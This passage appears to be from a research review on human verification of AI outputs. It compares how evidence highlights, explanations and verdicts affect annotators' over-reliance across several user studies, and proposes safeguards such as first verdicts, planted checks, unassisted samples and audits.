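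Overall, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers planned to let the assistant decide the confident cases and send the rest to people. The main experiment tested what to show those people.

It had one unassisted arm and nine assisted ones, with about 72 people in each. Some people saw only the assistant's search results, and others saw the search results with the quotations it had selected. Six arms added or substituted reasoning, verdicts and confidence in various combinations. In the last arm, people saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. These are the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

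| What annotators saw | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, assistant right | Accuracy, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence with search results | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is unpublished but follows from the other two figures in its row. The unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in one chart caption and 67.3% in the appendix, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts.

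Evidence with search results was the only aid that helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7% overall). Reasoning with a verdict helped more than evidence when the assistant was right, but it lowered accuracy by about 16 points when the assistant was wrong, even though the interface warned people in several places that the information could mislead them.

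The harm from showing reasoning and a verdict is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The overall gain from evidence (p = .023) isn't significant after correction for nine comparisons. The uncorrected p-value would be enough if the researchers had singled out this comparison in advance, but they describe several competing expectations. The losses from showing reasoning and a verdict, with or without confidence, both have p-values below .001 and remain significant after correction. The loss from showing a verdict and confidence without reasoning (p = .042) does not.

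"No detectable harm" also doesn't rule out some harm. The paper gives standard errors for several other arms, and if the one for evidence was similar, the confidence interval for the 2.5-point gain on sentences the assistant judged wrongly runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 11. People in the evidence arm never saw the assistant's verdict, so "assistant wrong" doesn't mean that the quotations were misleading, as Jain and colleagues point out. Some may have been good evidence from which the model drew the wrong conclusion.

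Two follow-ups retested the same aid. In one, people could double their hourly pay by being accurate. Their accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, which isn't a significant difference (p = .35), and they still over-relied on the reasoning and verdicts. The other was a later wave with about 471 people in each of four arms, drawn from the same pool after it had gained practice. Unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was now 74.1%, and evidence no longer helped. The most leading aid, which showed everything including the confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

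Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. When software decided the cases where its confidence was high and people voted on the rest without evidence, 89.3% of the final verdicts were correct. The figure was 91.3% when people saw evidence, but that result came from a later round open to people who had already done the task. In the practised wave, the same procedure was 90.3% accurate without evidence and 90.5% accurate with it.

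Every aid made annotators slower, and search results alone slowed them most. All annotators were free to search the web anyway, so the assistant's output was extra text to read. Highlighting a document that annotators have to read in any case shouldn't slow them in the same way, but this trial can't confirm that.

### Similar accuracy, very different mistakes

Irons and colleagues compared showing people a whole article, three retrieved passages or a model's written explanation. Their 162 participants, 54 in each group, checked 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers that GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, extracted from the articles were all correct, so the researchers also asked it for plausible wrong answers and made 30% of the answers shown to participants wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut their raids on the nests of the capercaillie,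 a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The planted answer claimed a 35% rise in breeding success.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per right verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy on correct answers (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

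The explanation group accepted far more than 70% of the answers, although only 70% were correct, which is a warning sign of overreliance. A recommendation based only on the first row would favor the explanations, because they were the fastest and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = .08).

The first two rows are enough to work out how many errors each group caught. Accuracy and acceptance both count the correct answers that people accepted. Accuracy adds the incorrect answers they rejected, and acceptance adds the incorrect ones they let through. If d is the share of incorrect answers that people rejected, then

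accuracy − acceptance = 0.30 × (2d − 1)

For the explanation group, the left side is −5.7 points, so d = 40%, meaning these people let through about 60% of the errors. The PDF group let through 26% and the passages group 19%. Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group did significantly worse on incorrect answers than either of the other groups.

By the signal detection formulas from the previous section, sensitivity was nearly the same in all three groups, at 1.97 for the PDF, 1.87 for passages and 1.83 for explanations. The criterion was 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15, respectively. Going by these group averages, people with explanations could tell correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as the others, but they were much more willing to accept answers.

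The similar overall accuracy also depends on the 30% error rate. If only 6% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 90% with the PDF, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations. Explanations would have looked best even though people missed the most errors with them.

The researchers, though, prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", while telling participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. For some of the wrong answers, the explanation contradicted the answer, which probably accounts for some of the errors that people caught. The trial therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for an impartial check. Impartial checks would presumably do less harm, but many products ask a model to explain its own answer, and that explanation will usually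 support it.

Asking people only about the aid would not have revealed the problem. People given explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the PDF or the passages, with average ratings from 5.5 to 5.7 out of 7. But they trusted the AI that had written the answers more, at 5.4 against 4.1 with the PDF and 4.3 with passages. Confidence in their own verdicts was about the same in all three groups.

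Showing passages may also have made some answers harder to verify. The researchers separated simple answers, such as the location of a study, from answers that combined several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal. The aids made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesised answers, the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the passages group, but that difference wasn't significant after correction (p = .08). The passages group accepted fewer synthesised answers than the PDF group did, perhaps because people rejected an answer when they couldn't confirm all of it from three paragraphs. The analysis was exploratory, but the result is what one would expect when an answer draws on six places in an article and the annotator can see only three.

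### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* had found much the same in 2023, using GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its 80 crowd workers, 16 in each arm, judged claims that other people had based on Wikipedia and written to be as misleading as possible. The passages were ten Wikipedia paragraphs. The model's explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

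| What annotators saw | Accuracy, explanation right | Accuracy, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. On these figures, explanations give better overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. People also worked faster with explanations, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

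Showing the passages alongside the explanation did little to protect people when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy on those claims was 43%, which isn't reliably different from the 35% with the explanation alone, and the time per claim rose to 2.7 minutes. With only 16 people per arm, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result doesn't support the common design of showing a tool's conclusion with the evidence underneath as a safeguard.

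When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labelled this false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. Similarly, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people given a wrong AI answer were right 30% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself and 17% if it didn't. Spotting contradictions is a weak defence because it works only while models make clumsy mistakes.

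### Highlights beside a verdict

None of these experiments varied highlighting, but *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did, in a study of tutoring. The 95 participants, about half trained tutors and the rest crowd workers, read tutors' praise of students and judged whether it was effective. GPT-4 supplied verdicts, which were right on 80% of the items. Participants saw the verdict alone, with written reasoning, with highlights on the parts of the praise that met the standard, or with both reasoning and highlights. Everyone judged 20 items in each of these four conditions and 20 without any AI.

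The table gives the share of wrong judgements on items where the AI's verdict was wrong:

| What participants saw | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasoning | 72% | 84% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict accounted for most of the harm to people's accuracy. Adding reasoning increased that harm (p = .004), while adding highlights had no significant effect (p = .48). Reasoning also helped people accept the AI's correct verdicts, so neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The tutors followed the AI less than the crowd workers did. This made them more accurate when it was wrong but reduced their accuracy by more when it was right, so they were slightly less accurate overall.

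This is only weak evidence that highlights are less persuasive than prose. Each person saw just four wrong verdicts per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect of highlighting. The highlights also marked the text being judged rather than evidence in a source, and they always appeared with a verdict, which may have left them little room to influence anyone. They nearly doubled the time per item, from about 6 seconds to about 12. People don't need to search a short piece of praise, so the highlights saved them no time and gave them something extra to think about.

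### Evidence that people have to open

Some tools put the evidence behind a link, on the assumption that anyone with doubts will follow it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who answered factual questions that most people get wrong, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers were right half the time, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to websites.

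| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy, answer right | Accuracy, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links made people more accurate both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation removed most of the benefit on wrong answers. However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links, but clicking was voluntary, so the people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Links also raised people's confidence in their answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, so some people seem to have taken the presence of links as a sign that the answer was reliable.

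In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) instead put the evidence on the same page as the claim, in boxes that opened with a click. Their 208 participants each assessed eight fact-checking claims with the help of an AI verdict and a certainty score. Of the participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison with Kim and colleagues, but the gap is large. It suggests that people will read evidence if it takes almost no effort to reach, and a highlight in a source already on screen takes even less.

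Warren and colleagues also varied the explanation, showing some people reasons for the verdict, others reasons for the model's uncertainty, and others neither. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People treated the explanation as a substitute for some of the reading, but they didn't follow wrong advice significantly more often. Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

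The researchers suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't test it. (The link between low trust and use of evidence in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from this same study and isn't separate support.)

In trial sessions for their study, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false. People read the evidence and often ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To get them to engage with the AI, the researchers asked them instead whether they would use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. This comes from only a handful of sessions, but it suggests asking annotators about the claim ("does the source support this?") rather than about the software ("do you accept this verdict?").

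Readable evidence can also mislead. The documents in this study carried no source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. Annotators checking a claim against a fixed source don't have to judge the source's reliability, but they may still find a highlighted sentence full of numbers more decisive than the plain sentence that contradicts it.

### Marking doubt instead of support

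Highlighting can also point to text that may be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery firm, based on cargo space relative to length. In their first experiment, people using a search tool built on GPT-3.5 were faster than those using an ordinary search engine, and about as accurate when the tool was right. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for example, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them down.

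In the second experiment, some people saw colours marking the parts of the answer in which the model had less confidence. They noticed substantially more of the errors and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. This makes sense because the highlights in HoT made people readier to accept an answer, while a mark that means "check this" makes them less ready to accept it.

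An annotator who checks only the coloured parts of an answer will miss errors in the unmarked parts, where the model was confident but wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many errors could be missed, although their confidence scores apply to an assistant's verdicts and not to passages of an answer. Their assistant gave about 236 wrong verdicts on the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, and the other 125 were among sentences on which it was more confident. Although its confidence was fairly well calibrated, flagging only the low-confidence sentences would have missed more than half of its mistakes.

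How useful the marks are also depends on how they are chosen. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a study of programmers in which marking the code that people were most likely to edit worked better than marking the code the model was least sure of. But in an editing trial by Sarti and colleagues, marks on suspected errors didn't make professional translators consistently faster.

### Showing both sides

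If one explanation sways people towards its conclusion, adding a second that argues the opposite might counteract this. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested this by asking the model to argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but where it had been right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, lower than with passages. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their arm with two opposing write-ups. It caused no over-reliance, but when the assistant's verdict was right, people did no better than unaided. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten arms. This may be partly because the model had no training in arguing both sides and people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest arm.

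A more basic problem is that a model asked to defend a false claim will sometimes make something up. One claim in the 2023 trial was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he actually ranked fifth. The explanation supporting the claim contained the same error, attributed to Wikipedia, while the opposing explanation contained the correct ranking. Readers who had only these two texts had to guess which was right. In about 42% of the reasons they gave, people said they had gone by which side argued better, which favours good writing as much as truth.

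Two-sided evidence avoids some of this, because software that must copy sentences word for word can't invent a quotation for the wrong side. For many claims one side will be empty, which is informative as long as the selector is good at finding contrary text. *eTracer* came closest to testing this, and its red highlights for contradicting sentences helped, but nobody yet knows how much of the gain would remain with a real selector that makes mistakes.

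### Separate passages or true highlights

Most of the evidence about the ladder comes from tools that present evidence apart from its source, and not from highlights in the text.

| Study | Form of the evidence or marks | Where people also saw a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations from websites, in a separate list | In some arms |
| Irons and colleagues | Separate passages, without the article | In the explanation arm |
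| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | Separate passages, with keywords highlighted in every arm | In the arms with a single explanation |
| Kim and colleagues | Links to websites | In every arm, as the AI's answer |
| Warren and colleagues | Separate documents that opened on the page | In every arm |
| Chen and colleagues | True highlights, in the text under judgement | In every arm with AI |
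| Spatharioti and colleagues | True highlights, marking doubtful parts of the output | In the output itself |

None of the seven studies tested highlighting the supporting text inside a source. PageGuide did, with good results, but it didn't compare highlights with explanations or verdicts.

Highlighting sentences in a full article could work better or worse than showing separate passages. Someone who sees only three paragraphs knows that the rest of the article is missing and may reject an answer that the paragraphs don't fully cover, as people seem to have done in the trial by Irons and colleagues. Someone who sees the whole article with three highlighted sentences can read beyond them, which should help with synthesised answers, but they may also assume that the software has already checked the rest.

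Until somebody tests this, the most defensible default is to highlight both supporting and contrary sentences in the full source, and to leave out the explanation and the verdict. The case for leaving them out is stronger than the case for the highlights, because several trials found that people followed wrong explanations or verdicts, while in the largest trial evidence alone helped modestly and the benefit disappeared with practice. For claims that draw on many parts of a document, annotators can instead read the whole source, or the project can split the claim into parts that one or two sentences can settle. An explanation is easier to justify where a missed error does little harm and annotators' time is expensive, provided the model writing it has to check the claim rather than defend it.

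The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would compare four conditions: no aid, highlights, an explanation, and both, with the full source on screen in each. The main outcome should be accuracy on incorrect outputs. Some highlights and some explanations should be misleading, on different items, to test whether annotators follow the highlight or the explanation when one of them is wrong.

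## Keeping annotators' judgements independent in a running project

A trial shows how highlights affected one group of annotators over a short period. In daily use, annotators settle into habits, and developers update both the selector and the model that writes the outputs. A project therefore needs safeguards that continue after the trial.

### Instructions

Telling annotators to treat highlights as suggestions is easy, but it doesn't make their verdicts independent, because someone can sincerely follow the instruction and still stop reading once a highlight looks convincing. Kryściński and colleagues gave this instruction in the FactCCX experiment but still acknowledged possible bias, and they didn't test whether annotators had followed it.

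Warnings can change people's behaviour without improving it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. A reminder to verify the advice helped people decide when to follow it on the admission questions, but not on the estimates. The study's three interventions generally made people less willing to follow both good and bad advice.

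Instructions are more useful if they explain what the software did, for example, "The software marked sentences that resemble the claim. It has not judged the claim, and it may have missed a sentence that contradicts it." Instructions can also require annotators to search the source for the main name or number before accepting a claim.

A question during the task may work better than a general warning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Over-reliance fell most when people had to examine the plan's assumptions, and this didn't make the task more mentally demanding. People found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question reduced over-reliance less. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit over asking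 one.

A similar question for highlights would be "What does the claim say that the marked sentence doesn't?" In the B.B. King example, it would draw annotators' attention to who was resting at home. Nobody seems to have tested such a question with highlighted evidence.

### A verdict before the highlight

A stronger safeguard is to record the annotator's verdict before showing the highlight. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this idea. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

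Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing", because they are meant to make people think before they follow advice. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
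|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those working without it. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People who trusted the AI or liked the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a display by popularity.

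A first verdict offers less protection when the evidence seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. When they had been right unaided and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the model's citations supported its answer, and 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have thought a citation supported the model's answer because the model had already persuaded them. Still, the gap is large enough that a project should store the first verdict rather than let the final one overwrite it.

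People can also hold on to a first verdict too firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. After seeing the AI's findings, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. They also agreed less with each other, with a kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.55 for radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start. Because independence lowers agreement, a project that rewards high kappas would wrongly choose to show the AI's findings first.

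The evidence on time is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found an average of about 190 seconds per X-ray with either order, but with so few radiologists the true averages could differ by more than 80 seconds. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens:

| | Advice first | Own answer first | No AI |
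|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no time pressure | 48 s | 65 s | 63 s |
| Experiment 2, no time pressure | 76 s | 79 s | 86 s |
| Experiment 2, time pressure | 41 s | 55 s | 44 s |

In the first experiment, answering before seeing the advice cancelled the time the advice saved. In the second, the order made a significant difference only when people were under time pressure. They were then faster if they saw the advice first, but they followed 59% of the wrong or inferior suggestions, compared with 44% when they answered first. Annotators who are paid a fixed price per item are probably under some time pressure too.

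Highlights save time by shortening the search for evidence, so they save none if annotators see them only after reaching a first verdict. In the FactCCX experiment, a check took about 225 seconds without highlights and 178 with them. If looking at the highlights after a first verdict takes another 20 seconds, the check takes about 245 seconds in total, which is longer than a check with no highlights.

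Asking for a first verdict on only a random 10% of claims takes less time. The average check would then take about 185 seconds, still a saving of 18%. The project can track how often annotators change their minds, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". This measure needs no gold labels, but it can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so someone should recheck the claims that annotators first rejected and then accepted.

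### Pre-filled answers

A pre-filled answer is a stronger suggestion than highlighted evidence, because an annotator who does nothing accepts it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, pre-selected themes led to high agreement among annotators but didn't save time. Annotators averaged 66 seconds per quote with them and 54 seconds without suggestions, although assisted annotators also had to rate the suggestions.

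*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Splitting a question into smaller tasks, without showing the model's answers, didn't produce the same over-reliance. A checking tool should therefore leave the verdict field empty, even if the software has produced one.

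Zouhar and colleagues tested a partly pre-filled form with 21 professional translators judging English-to-German machine translations. GPT-4 marked suspected errors, and the translators could remove, change or add marks. They then scored each passage, usually a sentence, from 0 to 100 in a field the software left blank.

| | No AI | Pre-filled error marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
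| Time per marked error | 71 s | 31 s |
| Time per passage | 58 s | 52 s |
| Agreement on the translators' own scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Agreement on scores calculated from the marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |

Agreement here is a rank correlation between two annotators' scores, not a kappa. The time per marked error fell by more than half, mainly because there were over three times as many marks and software had supplied most of them. The time per passage, which is what a project pays for, fell by only 10%. (The published 71 seconds must come from a separate calculation, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is 129.)

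Agreement rose most on the scores calculated from the marks, and Zouhar and colleagues attribute this to the pre-filling. They regard the smaller rise in agreement on the translators' own scores as a real improvement, because the AI didn't suggest those scores. But the translators had all just reviewed the same marks, so shared anchoring could have raised that agreement too.

### Planted checks

Zouhar and colleagues also tested for blind acceptance. In every 100 passages, they included 12 with a planted error that was deliberately left unmarked in the AI's annotations. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with the words "squirrels are never". Each annotator also saw the undamaged version.

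| | No AI | Pre-filled error marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the damaged version lower than the original | 86% | 76% |

The first row suggests that the AI's marks didn't stop people from looking for other errors, but the second suggests that they did. Annotators also edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is evidence against growing complacency, though they could have accepted too much from the start. In almost nine out of ten passages where the AI marked no errors, annotators added none. This could mean that the AI rarely missed an error, or that annotators trusted unmarked passages.

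A project that checks claims needs planted items that look like ordinary mistakes, because nonsense words mainly test whether annotators are paying attention. The best source is the errors found in earlier rechecks. Some planted items should be incorrect claims with the contradicting sentence left unhighlighted, and others should be incorrect claims with a highlight on a sentence that appears to support them. A few correct claims with irrelevant highlights would show whether annotators have begun to reject any claim the highlights don't support.

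Annotators should judge the same planted items with and without highlights. A 60% catch rate with highlights is alarming if the rate without them is 75%, but not if it is 58%. Results for individuals are very uncertain, since someone who catches 7 out of 10 could have a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Even for a whole project, small changes take time to detect. At 50 planted judgements a week in each arm, it takes seven weeks to collect the 343 per arm needed in the earlier example, or 13 weeks if we allow for repeated judgements by the same people.

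Planted checks also change the behaviour they measure. The translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document before a planted error and 73% in the document after it. Some extra suspicion may be useful, but people who distrust all highlights will lose the benefit of the good ones. The project should exclude planted items from its published results.

### A permanent unassisted sample

Planted checks cover only errors that someone thought of. To monitor for other errors, a project should keep a random share of its claims, perhaps 10%, unhighlighted for as long as it uses highlights. An initial trial is not enough, because the benefit of highlights can fade as annotators gain practice, as it did in Jain and colleagues' study, and because a new model may make different mistakes.

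The unassisted verdicts are also the safest for comparing models. In the translation study, annotators who were shown GPT-4's error marks ranked a GPT-4 system as the best translator. That ranking may be correct, but Zouhar and colleagues treat it as a sign of possible bias and advise against using AI-assisted verdicts to evaluate automatic metrics.

Switching highlights on and off at random could change how annotators behave. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, one group received advice before answering some puzzles, after giving their own answer to others, and not at all on the rest. Without time pressure, this group over-relied on advice shown first more than people who always received it first. The difference disappeared under time pressure. Removing highlights for a whole session may be better than removing them for every tenth claim, although nobody has compared the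 two with highlighted evidence.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied more than others in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis, making the more reliant people answer hard puzzles first raised their accuracy from 55% to 70% under time pressure. A project could use the same approach for annotators who repeatedly fail planted checks, instead of slowing everyone down.

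### Highlights for one annotator in three

If three people judge every claim, showing highlights to only one of them keeps the other two verdicts independent. The benefit of this independence is clear in the earlier model of a shared suggestion, where each annotator is right 75% of the time alone and follows the suggestion with probability 0.4.

| | No highlights | One of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
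| Majority right, if the suggestion is right 75% of the time | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| All three wrong, if the suggestion is right 75% of the time | 1.6% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Majority right, if the suggestion is right 90% of the time | 84.4% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Working time saved, at FactCCX's speeds | 0% | 7% | 21% |

If only one of the three annotators sees the highlights, mediocre highlights no longer cause correlated errors in the majority vote. The project gives up about half of the accuracy gain when highlights are good and two-thirds of the time saving, and it still has to pay for the spans. But every claim gets both assisted and unassisted verdicts, which can be compared without collecting a separate unassisted sample. Annotators should take turns with the highlights, perhaps a week at a time, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for effects of the display.

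A project can also save money without affecting independence by having two unassisted annotators judge each claim and adding a third only if they disagree. The final verdict is always the one a majority of three would give. If agreement matches what FactCCX's annotators reached without highlights, and both verdicts are equally common, two annotators disagree on about 42% of claims. The project then needs an average of 2.42 judgements per claim instead of 3, which is 19% fewer. That is almost as much as the 21% that highlights saved, although disputed claims may take longer than average.

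### An audit and a rule for withdrawal

Suppose annotators with highlights judge 1,000 outputs and accept 850. Other annotators then recheck a random 100 of the accepted outputs without seeing the highlights or the earlier verdicts. Their batch should also include some rejected outputs, so that they can't assume everything in it was accepted. If 6 of the 100 accepted outputs prove wrong, an estimated 6% of the 850 were wrongly accepted.

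For small shares like this, the Wilson formula gives a good 95% confidence interval:

interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.06, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 3% to 12%. At a rate of 6%, about 51 of the 850 accepted outputs would be errors, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 106.

This share differs from the false acceptance rate in earlier sections, which is the proportion of incorrect outputs that annotators accept. If 120 of the 150 rejected outputs were incorrect, the batch contained about 171 incorrect outputs and annotators accepted 30% of them. The share can therefore be only 6% even when annotators check poorly, if most outputs are correct.

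Recheckers also make mistakes. If they catch only 72% of errors, finding 6 suggests there were about 8. Two people should recheck each output independently, with an expert settling any disagreement.

The project should set a limit before the audit and compare the 6% result with it. If the limit is 2%, the whole interval lies above it, and the project should switch off the highlights at once. If the limit is 5%, the result is inconclusive and the audit should continue. In a sample of 100, the whole interval lies above 5% only if there are at least 10 errors. If a missed error could seriously harm someone, it is safer to suspend the highlights until a larger audit is complete.

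A high share of errors among outputs accepted with highlights doesn't prove that the highlights caused them, because the model may be making more errors. The project therefore also needs to audit accepted outputs from the unassisted sample. If 2 out of 100 are wrong there, compared with 6% with highlights, the difference is 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 370 rechecks in each arm. If the larger audit confirms the difference, the highlights should stay off. If the error rate is equally high in both arms, removing the highlights won't help, and the project needs more careful annotators or a better model.

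Frequent audits will sometimes raise a false alarm. A project whose true error share is exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of finding 10 or more errors in any one audit, but a 77% chance of doing so at least once in a year of weekly audits. Confirming the result with a second sample before permanently withdrawing the highlights greatly reduces this risk, and the highlights can stay off until that sample is checked.

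After withdrawing the highlights, the project team should recheck the outputs annotators accepted since the last satisfactory audit, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. The team should then restore the highlights only if a revised selector passes a new comparison that includes the errors annotators missed.
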